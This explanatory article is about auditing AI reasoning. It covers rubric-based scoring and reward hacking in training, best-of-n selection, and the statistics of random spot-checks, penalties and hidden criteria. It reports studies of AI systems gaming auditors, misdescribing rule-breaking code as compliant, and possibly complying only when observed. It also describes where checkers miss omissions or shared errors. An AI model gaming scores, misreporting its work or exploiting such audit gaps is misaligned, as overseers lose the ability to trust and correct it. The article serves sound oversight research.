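# Keeping audits of AI reasoning honest: random deep checks, hidden criteria, adversarial auditors and resolved outcomes

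## What a reasoning audit is and how it comes to be gamed

A reasoning audit scores the sources, assumptions and inferences behind an adviser's conclusion, as well as the conclusion itself. When the adviser is an AI system, it is called the producer. The overseer is the person or organisation that designs the audit and relies on its result, and the auditor is the person or AI system that carries it out. Most audits produce a numerical process score, usually a weighted sum over criteria such as "every figure has a source".

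People audit reasoning because they often have to act before anyone can tell whether the conclusion was right. A government advised to buy a drug ahead of an epidemic must decide before it knows whether the epidemic will come, but it can already check the reasoning behind the advice for some faults. In 2026 a US federal judge blocked new rules for teen pregnancy prevention grants, partly because of the evidence behind them. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that the grant documents cited seven articles, two of which appeared to be invented and three more of which were missing from the journals credited with them. The judge called this a hallmark of AI-generated citations. Paoli's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025) describes a similar failure at the consultancy Deloitte, whose healthcare report for a Canadian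 provincial government cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. Looking up the references could have caught either problem before the documents went out.

### A memo with 40 claims

Most faults are harder to see than a missing article. Suppose an AI system writes a memo advising a health ministry on whether to stockpile an antiviral drug. The memo recommends buying the drug and makes 40 claims. Some are facts with a source, such as a trial's finding that the drug shortened hospital stays by two days. Others are calculations (the cost of covering a tenth of the population), assumptions (the drug keeps for five years) or inferences (a stockpile is cheaper than emergency purchases). The memo also includes a dated forecast, a 30% probability that demand will exceed ordinary supply by 31 December 2027.

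Two of the 40 claims are false. The trial found the shorter stays only in patients over 65, and the cost calculation uses the price of half a course of treatment. Nobody at the ministry knows about these errors or how many to expect. To find out, an expert would have to read the trial, redo the calculations and ring the manufacturer about shelf life. At half a day per claim, that would take four working weeks, and the ministry has only one week. So it gives the memo to an AI auditor with a checklist.

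### How a score turns into an incentive

Machine-learning researchers call such a checklist a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way of scoring with one: the auditor marks each criterion, multiplies the mark by the criterion's weight and adds up. With yes-or-no marks, and dividing by the total weight so that the result lies between 0 and 1,

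process score = (weight of the criteria met) ÷ (weight of all criteria).

Suppose the ministry's checklist has ten points: three for citing a source for every figure, two for stating the assumptions, two for giving a cost range, two for discussing an objection, and one for making no claim that its own source contradicts. The current memo loses only the last point and scores 0.9, or 1.0 if the auditor never opens the trial. A second draft that corrects both errors but leaves out the objection scores 0.8, so the worse memo gets the higher score.

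As long as the ministry only reads the score, that is just a measurement error. It becomes an incentive once the score determines how the producer writes in future or which draft reaches the minister. Gaming means raising the process score without improving the reasoning it is meant to measure.

In reinforcement learning, the producer writes several answers to the same question, an AI auditor scores each against the checklist, and the training program adjusts the producer's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats over thousands of questions. Shan and Shao cite technical reports suggesting that the makers of several production models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, train with criteria of this kind. Training strengthens any habit that earns points, so the producer can learn to exploit a weakness in the auditor without intending to cheat or knowing that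 the weakness exists.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the auditor's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term and random noise. The bias term covers the auditor's biases, such as favoring answers that are long, flatter the reader or claim to be correct. Gaming is growth in that term during training. The bias toward answers that claim to be correct can be large. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), such answers averaged 0.83 at first, and 0.42 when a model regraded them under instructions not to reward the claim alone.

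An overseer can also leave the producer untouched, ask for many drafts and keep the one with the best score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an example small enough to calculate exactly. A producer can write five kinds of output. The commonest is worthless, and the third commonest is the best, with a true quality of 0.9. The two rarest are mediocre and poor, but the scorer overrates both and gives the poor one full marks. If F is the chance that a single draft scores no higher than a given kind of output, and F′ the chance that it scores strictly lower, then the best of n drafts is of that kind with probability Fⁿ − F′ⁿ. Putting Wahi's values into this formula gives:

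| Drafts | Average score of the chosen draft | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of eight drafts is clearly better than using a single draft. With a hundred drafts, the search starts to find the rare ones that the scorer overrates, and the ministry would do better to pick one draft at random. The score keeps rising throughout, so the ministry can't use it to detect the decline in quality.

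A flawed score does not always cause this decline. If the scorer overrated every output by the same amount, the ranking would be correct and selection would do no harm. The harm comes when the scorer overrates some outputs more than others and training or selection can reach those outputs. The decline can begin at different points. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with trained scoring models in which true quality rose and then fell as the number of drafts grew, and others in which it fell from the start.

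Revising the producer's instructions is a third way an audit can come to be gamed. Wahi reports a case close to a reasoning audit, from a production system that identifies defects. One revision adopted the AI judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of outputs whose stated rationale satisfied the judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

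### What happened when a model trained against medical checklists

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the auditor's faults in such cases from the checklist's. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own checklist. One training run used a weak AI auditor, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger auditor agreed on 92% of criteria with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in the training. These checklists score answers rather than a full trail of reasoning, but the scoring works in the same way.

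Under the weak auditor, the training score rose while the panel's score levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of the model's newly gained credit that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% over the run. Often the auditor had given credit for a criterion with two requirements when the model had met only one. Under the strong auditor, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, so a better auditor prevented much of the gaming.

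Training with the strong auditor still made the answers worse overall. With the checklist in hand, the panel of three models preferred the trained model to the original, untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklist, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness, and their overall rating fell by 1.02. They were also nearly three times as long as the original model's answers.

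Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted almost 13,000 checklist items by what the auditor had to look for. Items that require the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that require the absence of errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. Training raised the model's success on the presence items from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the absence items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Presence items dominate because people writing a checklist can list what a good answer contains but cannot easily list every way an answer could mislead.

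There are reasons to be cautious about the headline figures. The judges without a checklist were also language models, and they were instructed to count false claims and mark down a long list containing mistakes, so some of their preference for the original came from those instructions. Human experts' labels supported the panel's marking of individual criteria, but no experts compared whole answers. Each setting had one training run, and the link between presence items and worse answers is a correlation. On questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with checklists written by physicians, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

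*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also found this reversal. It trained another small model on medical checklists and tested it on criteria that physicians had written and that training had not used. The model's score on ordinary checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria, which cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI judge did the marking here too.

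*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts much of the blame on the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for hard ones. Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. They then grouped the same criteria, word for word, so that a group counted only if an answer met every criterion in it. Training on the regrouped list brought the physicians' score up to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss, so the weighted sum cannot be the whole explanation. Training on checklists does not always do damage, since a model trained on writing tasks under the same additive scoring improved by 16 points on the equivalent measure.

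### Why a longer checklist does not solve it

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some distortion remains no matter how many missing criteria the overseer adds. Their proof assumes that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation measures only some of them, that the producer responds to the evaluation and has limited effort, and that effort on any one dimension brings diminishing returns.

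Let *w* be the value that the overseer places on a dimension, *r* the reward that the evaluation gives for it, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation rather than the overseer's real aims drives the producer's behaviour. The producer behaves as if a measured dimension were worth λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)*w*. The producer therefore always values unmeasured dimensions least relative to their true value, and gives them less effort than the overseer would want. As a result, the total value is less than the same effort could have achieved.

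Suppose the memo's value depends equally on whether each figure has a citation, which the audit measures (with *r* equal to *w*), and whether the cited source supports the figure, which the audit doesn't measure. Suppose also that quality on each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of effort is then 50 to 50. When λ is 0.5, the producer puts 80% of the effort into providing citations and 20% into making sure the sources support the figures, and the memo loses about 5% of its value. When λ is 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is 23%.

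The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people paid by results shift their effort towards the tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang present their theorem as an instance of that result. They also argue that when an AI system uses many tools, quality depends on how each pair of tools works together, and the number of pairs grows much faster than any likely budget for evaluation. The number of pairs of claims grows in the same way, so 40 claims make 780 pairs, any of which might be inconsistent.

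The theorem proves less than its title suggests. It compares the audited producer with an ideal one, not with an unaudited one. The model fixes total effort, so it rules out what may be the main practical benefit of an audit, making the producer work harder. The shortfall from the ideal also shrinks when one kind of effort serves two purposes, as when a producer has to read a source properly in order to cite it. The derivation fixes in advance which dimensions the evaluation measures, so it doesn't cover an overseer who keeps the producer from knowing what will be checked.

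### What an overseer can do about it

An overseer who does not trust the process score has two other ways to find the truth. Deep verification means checking a claim as fully as the overseer can, which takes too many resources to do for every claim. It can be done now, since the ministry can send someone to read the trial. A resolved outcome is an event, now known, that a forecast or piece of advice was about. It may be easy to observe, but it comes late, and the ministry will have spent its money long before it learns at the end of 2027 whether demand exceeded supply.

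Four safeguards build on these. An overseer can spot-check by deeply verifying a sample of claims that the producer cannot predict, so a false claim anywhere in the memo risks being caught. The overseer can hide the criteria or keep changing them, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does by removing a random part of the checklist at each training step. Auditors can earn rewards for the faults they find, which gives them a reason to read the trial report instead of just checking that it is cited. And the overseer can recalibrate, using verified claims and resolved outcomes to re-estimate how far to trust a process score or how much each criterion should count. Recalibration draws on work such as *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which looks for signs of good reasoning that correlate with accurate forecasts.

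## What fully checking a sample of claims can show

The ministry's expert cannot check all 40 claims in a week but can check a few properly. Spot-checking avoids the checklist's main weakness because the expert judges whether a claim is true rather than whether the memo has the features of a good one. How much the ministry learns depends on what a full check can establish about a claim and how well the few checked claims represent the rest.

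### What it takes to check one claim

To verify a sourced fact in depth, a checker starts by opening the source. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, the cited pages did not confirm 10–20% of the claims. One report said that a British competition inquiry into Amazon closed in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for a takeover but cited a page that had never existed. Checking whether a source supports a claim is therefore separate from checking whether the claim is true. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a source can be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so a full check also covers the wider literature and can take hours. The ministry's expert would read the trial, notice that only patients over 65 had shorter stays, and then look for other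 trials.

For a calculation, the expert redoes the sum and traces every number to its source. Redoing the sum alone would miss the error in the memo's cost figure, which is multiplied correctly from a real price that covers only half a course. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that errors of this sort are the most common in papers written by AI research agents. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers, and about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of the misattributed ones. Automatic checking also works best on arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a program that translates financial claims into logic and tests them against filed accounts.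 The program accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing methods accepted between 6 and 92.

An inference needs a different test, because it can be wrong even when every fact behind it is right. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) took 46 false answers that AI agents had given after a tool described its results in misleading words, and showed each to two AI verifiers from other developers. When the verifiers saw only the tool's output, they accepted 96% of the answers if asked whether the evidence supported them and 98% if asked whether they were correct. When they also saw the missing facts, they accepted 61% if asked about support and none if asked about correctness. The answers had been selected for being false, so this last result doesn't predict how the method would do elsewhere. Still, to test the inference that a stockpile is cheaper than emergency purchases, the expert would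 need to know what past emergency purchases cost, even if the memo never mentions them.

The expert can ask the manufacturer how long the drug keeps, and can rework the memo with a shelf life of three years to see whether the recommendation still holds. Other assumptions, such as the demand forecast, have no right answer yet. The expert can check the forecast's inputs but can't show this week that the forecast is false.

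Careful checks often leave claims undecided. In *VERISCORE* (2024), annotators compared claims from AI-written text with search results and labelled 42.2% of the items inconclusive. The researchers rechecked 15 of these by reading full pages and searching further. They confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, judged two too vague to check and could not settle the rest. An undecided claim may still be true. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic tracer that was right on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. Human annotators could trace most of the numbers it had declined to certify (57% in one sample and 72% in another).

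Experts make mistakes too. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written reports in their own fields and hid test claims with known answers among the real ones. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four-fifths of the test claims contained planted errors, so the specialists must have missed at least about 24% of the errors, even if they also misjudged every sound claim. AI systems then challenged the existing verdicts with evidence, and after four rounds of ruling on these challenges, the specialists reached 90.9% accuracy. Their low first score probably had more to do with time and attention than with ignorance of the subject.

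The verdict also depends on what the overseer counts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited medical notes written by AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the record. They gave one model the same 1,295 suspected errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% when told to reject every suspicion it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% when told to judge like an informal reviewer about to sign the note. An overseer who wants to count false claims has to set the standard first. For instance, the memo's claim about hospital stays is false if it refers to patients in general, but a lenient reader might call it true but incomplete.

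### What five clean checks are worth

Suppose the ministry can spare its expert for half the week, which is enough for five claims, and picks the five at random. Suppose also that a check always gives the right verdict. The memo passes if all five claims turn out to be true. At the start 38 of the 40 are true, and each true claim drawn leaves one fewer for the next draw, so the chance of a pass is

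38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38 × 35/37 × 34/36 ≈ 0.76.

For a report with *n* claims, *f* of them false and *b* checked, the same reasoning gives

*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) ÷ C(*n*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. The flawed memo gets through about three times in four.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out what an overseer should conclude from a pass. Let *p* be the probability, before any checking, that the report contains no false claims. A flawless report always passes and a flawed one passes with probability *q*, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a report which passed is flawless is

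value of a pass = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If the ministry first thought the memo was equally likely to be flawless or to contain two false claims, a pass after half a week of expert work raises the probability that it is flawless from 50% to 57%. The ministry's prior opinion of the producer matters far more, since a ministry that started at 90% would end at 92%, and one that started at 20% would end at 25%. A failed check is much more informative than a pass, because with a perfect checker it proves that the memo contains a false claim, but a memo with two false claims fails only 24% of the time.

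The memo would need at least 18 false claims for five checks to have a 95% chance of catching one. The pattern is similar in larger collections. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculate that if every item has a 10% chance of selection, an audit has a better than 99% chance of selecting at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10% chance of selecting a single bad one. Spot-checks are therefore likely to expose a careless producer, but will probably miss two mistakes in an otherwise careful memo.

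The confidence the ministry needs depends on the stakes. If accepting a sound report gains *V* and accepting an unsound one loses *L*, Bańka and Chudziak show that accepting a report that passes is worthwhile once the probability that it is sound reaches *L* ÷ (*V* + *L*). If a mistake loses four times as much as a success gains, this threshold is 80%. To reach it from even odds, the expert would have to check 20 of the memo's 40 claims, which takes two working weeks. Reaching 90% would take 27 claims.

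These figures assume a perfect checker, and the specialists in *DeepFact* were far from perfect. If the expert recognises a false claim only 60% of the time and never rejects a true one, the flawed memo's chance of passing five checks rises from 76% to 85%, and a memo that passes has a 54% chance of containing no false claims. Even if the expert checked all 40 claims, both errors would go undetected 16% of the time, and a memo that passed would have an 86% chance of containing no false claims.

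Financial auditors call these two problems sampling risk and nonsampling risk. According to *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, sampling risk shrinks as the sample grows, but nonsampling risk remains even when the auditor examines every item. If an AI checker reads all 40 claims in a few minutes, it removes the sampling risk, but the risk remains that the ministry will miss errors the checker doesn't recognise.

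### How true claims weaken the check

A producer can make a spot-check less informative by adding claims that are true. To see why, write the chance of a pass as a product with one factor per check:

*q* = (1 − *f*/*n*) × (1 − *f*/(*n* − 1)) × … × (1 − *f*/(*n* − *b* + 1)).

If the report gets longer while the number of false claims and the number of checks stay fixed, every factor of *q* grows, so *q* grows too. Because *q* is in the denominator of the value of a pass, that value falls. (If a report is so short that five checks must hit a false claim, *q* is zero, and adding claims can only raise it.) The table gives the results for a report with two false claims and even odds at the start. The figures for 10 and 80 claims are Bańka and Chudziak's, and the other two rows follow from the same formulas.

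| Claims in the report | Chance of passing 5 checks | Value of that pass | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations, assembling artificial reports from the labelled claims of two fact-checking datasets. As the reports grew from 10 to 80 claims, the share of all reports, flawless or flawed, that passed rose from 61% to 94%. An overseer who followed the pass rate would think that quality was improving, even though a pass was becoming weaker evidence of quality. The simulations agreed closely with the formula, but this was almost guaranteed because the datasets' own labels served as the checker. The simulations also don't show how real AI-written reports go wrong.

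The effect depends on whether the additional claims bring additional errors. When one claim in five was false at every length, the value of a pass fell only from 82% to 76%. Safe filler weakens the check, and a producer can learn to write it without intending to deceive. Checklist training made the medical model in the previous section write answers nearly three times as long, and giving points just for including an item would reward the same habit in a memo.

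If a length cap limited the memo to ten claims, five checks would yield 82%. But a decision on a stockpile may need more than ten claims, and a producer could pack three assertions into one sentence, so the ministry would have to define what counts as a single claim. A cap would also give the producer an excuse for leaving things out.

Another reply is to exclude filler from the claims being sampled. *Core* (2024) describes how a text can raise its factual precision, the share of its claims that are true, by stating trivial facts or by repeating the facts most likely to be right. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique. Sampling from those would undo much of the effect of padding, but somebody has to decide which claims are informative, and if an AI system decides, the producer has another scorer to satisfy. The ministry can also check the most important claims whether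 or not they are drawn. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should individually examine any item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, and the memo's cost figure would surely qualify.

### One memo or thousands

The arithmetic becomes much kinder when the ministry wants to judge the producer and not a particular memo. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, developed the argument for a different kind of fraud. A company that sells access to an AI model could save money by secretly running a cheaper model for some requests. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and then demands a proof of how the company computed the answers. If the company cheats on a fraction α of requests, and an audit exposes a dishonest answer with probability *d*, then *N* audits all come up empty with probability (1 − α*d*)ᴺ. To keep that probability down to η, the auditor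 needs

*N* = ln η ÷ ln(1 − α*d*).

The number of audits needed to detect cheating doesn't depend on the total number of requests. In a worked example from Guo and colleagues, the company cheats on 10% of requests, and an audit has only a 1% chance of exposing a dishonest answer. About 3,000 audits then give a 95% chance of at least one detection, whether the company handles a million requests or a billion.

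The same argument applies to reports. If 5% of a producer's claims are false, as in the memo, and the ministry draws claims at random from everything the producer wrote that year, 59 reliable checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. These checks take about six weeks of expert time, whether the producer wrote a hundred memos or ten thousand.

Some of the assumptions fit advice less well. Guo and colleagues consider only cheating on more than 10% of requests, because they reason that a company has nothing to gain from cheating on a negligible share. But a single false claim in one memo might decide a large purchase, and a producer that errs only when it matters is hard to catch, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of checks needed. They also assume that the company cannot tell an audit from an ordinary request.

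Honest mistakes also make the results of checks harder to interpret. In *IMMACULATE*, an honest company triggers an alarm on fewer than one request in 100,000, so the auditor can tolerate three alarms in 3,000 daily audits and reject the company at the fourth. A company that cheats on 10% of requests, with each dishonest answer exposed 1% of the time, would reach four alarms on at least 30% of days and almost certainly do so within a month. Memo-writing has no such gap between honest and dishonest behaviour, because a conscientious producer that gets 2% of its claims wrong would still have a 70% chance of at least one false claim in a sample of 59. The ministry would have to estimate the error rate and compare it with the rate it considers acceptable, which takes more checks than looking for a single false claim.

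In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert blindly reviewed 100 of the 14,274 claims that an AI verifier had accepted and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all the accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%, or 95 to 963 claims. An overseer can use this estimate to decide how far to rely on the verifier, but it doesn't identify the other wrong claims. Those may be more common where a second AI judge disagreed, since 3 of the 11 such claims in the sample were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

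A record like this also helps in judging a single memo, because it supplies the *p* needed to work out the value of a pass. If full checks of a producer's earlier memos had found nine in ten flawless, the ministry could start with 90% confidence that the new memo is flawless. That would raise its confidence more than five clean checks would, provided the producer still writes the same way.

### Faults that random checks miss

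A producer penalized for false claims can switch to claims too vague to falsify. If "the drug shortened hospital stays by two days" becomes "the drug can ease pressure on hospitals", the expert assigned to check it has nothing to look up. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which measures how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, puts checkability first among its criteria for this reason. Something similar may already be happening in scientific peer review. *Sem-Detect* (2026) counted an average of 0.32 false factual claims in reviews written by people and between 0.03 and 0.17 in reviews written by AI models. One explanation it offers is that the models engage with a paper more superficially and so make fewer specific claims. If so, a spot-check that counted only errors would rate the AI reviews higher even though they contain less substance.

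The ministry can counter vagueness by requiring the producer to attach a list of precise claims, each with its quantity, population, date and source, and sampling from that list. The entry about the trial would have to say which patients it covered. "All patients" would be plainly false, and "patients over 65" would show how little the trial supports buying the drug for everyone.

The ministry then needs a rule for listed claims that still turn out to be uncheckable. In the protocol of Karamuk and colleagues, a selected item that its owner fails to reveal counts as a failure, which removes the temptation to hide it. Under the more lenient PCAOB standard, the auditor asks whether the conclusion would change if the item were wrong, and looks for other evidence only if it would. The lenient rule suits memos better, because many claims in *VERISCORE* stayed inconclusive and many of Alfaqeeh and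 colleagues' uncertified numbers were traceable after all. But it makes evasion easier, and under either rule the producer can move its persuasion into the prose around the list.

Persuasion of that sort can work with true statements. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue for it. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the model was also told to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and belief still rose by 4.55 points. The increase in belief was smaller partly because the model sometimes declined to argue for the theory. When it did argue, the effect was 64% as large as the original. The experiment tested members of the public in short conversations,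 and it does not isolate the effect of selecting true facts because some false claims remained. But the effect persisted even in the conversations with the most accurate claims, which Costello and colleagues attribute to the model emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context.

Checking facts one at a time is a poor defence against this, because the fault lies in what the facts suggest together. *SoK* makes the general point that a logically sound claim can still mislead, and that splitting a text into small claims may keep them true but lose what they imply. The ministry can list the memo's main conclusions as separate claims, so that a random draw may select "a stockpile is cheaper than emergency purchases" and not only the prices behind it. The expert then has to test the whole inference against outside facts. These checks take the longest and leave the most room for disagreement.

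Sampling claims from the memo cannot reveal a consideration that the memo leaves out. The PCAOB standard describes the same problem in accounting. Sampling recorded sales cannot reveal unrecorded ones, so the auditor samples shipping documents and looks for each shipment in the books. The ministry could likewise sample from a register of trials, or from other suppliers' price offers, and check whether the memo accounts for each one.

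AI auditors need this help more than most, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found with medical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They introduced one fault into each accurate note and tested whether AI judges scored the faulty version lower. The eight judge designs did so in 79–94% of pairs when the fault was an added or altered statement, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact, where chance is 50%. Rewording the instructions or taking votes among judges did not raise detection to a usable level. Listing the facts established in the consultation and then looking for each one in the note did help. One such method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. Another flagged 24.6%, with false alarms on 2.7%. Both missed facts that had been removed from their proper place but were still mentioned in passing elsewhere.

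Even this modest success relied on a transcript that determined what the note should contain, and a stockpiling decision has no such transcript. Someone has to think of the cheaper alternative drug or the virus's likely resistance before anyone can notice that the memo leaves it out, which is one reason to pay auditors for the omissions they find.

The remaining fault is an error that the checker shares with the producer. The formula for *q* is misleadingly reassuring here, because extra checks won't catch a false claim that the checker believes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own as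 when it was another model's. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again seldom helped, because the new answer matched the old error 79% of the time.

It is unclear how much using a different model as the checker helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and judges of a different type, although disagreement among the human raters may explain part of that. By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of AI research reports and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average. These findings can all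 be true, because a small overlap may still exceed what chance would produce while leaving many errors that a second checker could catch.

Mistakes may be harder to catch when the model producing the reasoning is stronger. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as producers with 15 as verifiers. It found that weak producers contradict themselves in ways that reveal their mistakes, while strong ones carry an early mistake through a consistent argument that verifiers accept.

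Jin and colleagues had some success with narrower questions. They reduced the disagreement between two possible answers to one visible detail, had the model report that detail without seeing either answer, and used its report to choose between them. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. For the memo, this would mean giving the checker the trial report without the claim and asking which patients' hospital stays got shorter.

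## When the chance of a check deters gaming

Five random checks miss both errors in the ministry's memo about three times in four, so they make a poor filter. They could still be worth the expert's time if the chance of a check changed how the producer writes. Tax authorities, for example, examine few returns and rely on the chance of an examination to keep taxpayers honest.

The chance of a check can deter an AI system from gaming only if four premises hold. First, the producer's writing responds to the reward it can expect. Second, the producer cannot predict which claims the overseer will check. Third, checking a gamed claim exposes the gaming. Fourth, the producer bears the penalty, meaning that the penalty changes what it writes.

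### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that gaming a claim, for instance by stating a shelf life it never looked up, earns the producer *G* more than writing the claim honestly. The overseer checks the claim with audit probability *p*, and a check exposes the gaming with probability *d*, the detection rate. A producer whose gaming comes to light loses the gain and pays a penalty *P*. On average, gaming then earns

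(1 − *pd*) × *G* − *pd* × *P*

more than honesty. This is zero or less, so that gaming does not pay, when

*p* × *d* × (*G* + *P*) ≥ *G*.

Checking five of 40 claims gives *p* = 0.125. If the expert recognises gaming 80% of the time and the gain is 1, the condition becomes 0.1 × (1 + *P*) ≥ 1, so the penalty *P* must be at least 9. The next table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for other numbers of checks, and for an expert who recognises gaming only 60% of the time.

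| Claims checked out of 40 | Penalty needed at 80% detection | Penalty needed at 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 65.7 |
| 5 | 9 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

Taking back the points for a bad claim doesn't deter gaming unless the overseer checks every claim and catches every bad one. An ordinary checklist imposes only this penalty, because a failed claim scores zero, so a producer caught making a bad claim is no worse off than if it had left the claim out.

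Heavy penalties also hit honest producers. If the expert wrongly rejects 5% of the true claims he or she checks, the penalty has to rise from 9 to 9.6 to keep gaming unattractive. A producer whose 40 claims are all true can expect to lose 2.4 points to undeserved penalties, which is more than it could have gained by gaming two claims. It can reduce that loss by making fewer or vaguer claims, and vague claims are hard to spot-check.

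### Training, choosing among drafts, and announcing audits

Audits can change how a producer behaves in training even if it doesn't know they exist, because a failed check lowers the answer's reward. This shaping by reward differs from deterrence by anticipation, in which the producer avoids gaming because it expects a check. The overseer can draw the sample after the producer has finished writing, so the producer can't predict what will be checked unless the choice depends on the text, a problem the next section covers.

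However, training corrects only what the checks catch. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested whether AI agents would break the rules of a programming task to pass its tests. In their reports, 22% of the agents described rule-breaking code as compliant, and 33% of the solutions disguised a special case as a general rule. An auditor who read only the reports would have passed the agents that falsely claimed compliance, and training on that auditor's verdicts would have rewarded the false claim.

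*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) raises a deeper objection. Training penalises a violation only when someone notices it, so it can discourage gaming but cannot teach a norm against it. A large enough gain will outweigh the penalty, and a model that can tell when nobody is watching may take the penalty into account only when somebody is. This matters less inside a training run, because the overseer sets both the penalty and the maximum reward for a process score, and can keep the penalty larger. It matters more after deployment, where the model also encounters rewards set by other people. The paper adds that no behavioural test can show that a model complies when unobserved, since the test would have to observe it. Memos are a partial exception because they stay on file, and an expert can check today what the producer wrote last year, when it may have had no reason to expect an audit.

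Choosing among drafts is different because it doesn't change the model that writes them, so the possibility of a check doesn't improve any draft. Suppose the ministry asks for a hundred drafts, ten of which reach the top score by gaming, and spot-checks every draft before it chooses. If the spot-check exposes each gamed draft 10% of the time, the chance that it exposes all ten is one in ten billion. At least one gamed draft will almost certainly keep its top score, however heavy the penalty for the others. The ministry would do better to spend the expert's time checking the draft it is about to use.

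If a deployed producer only reads about audits, they can change its behavior only through what it expects. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes software that inserts a short statement of an agent's pay and authority into its instructions, audits its work at random, and promotes or demotes it based on its record. The proposal treats predictable audits as no better than none for an agent that games. A related idea is to hide whether a task is real. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, from the Global Priorities Institute, models an AI system that cannot tell a test from a real task. Such a system may behave well in both, or it may reveal its aims during the test.

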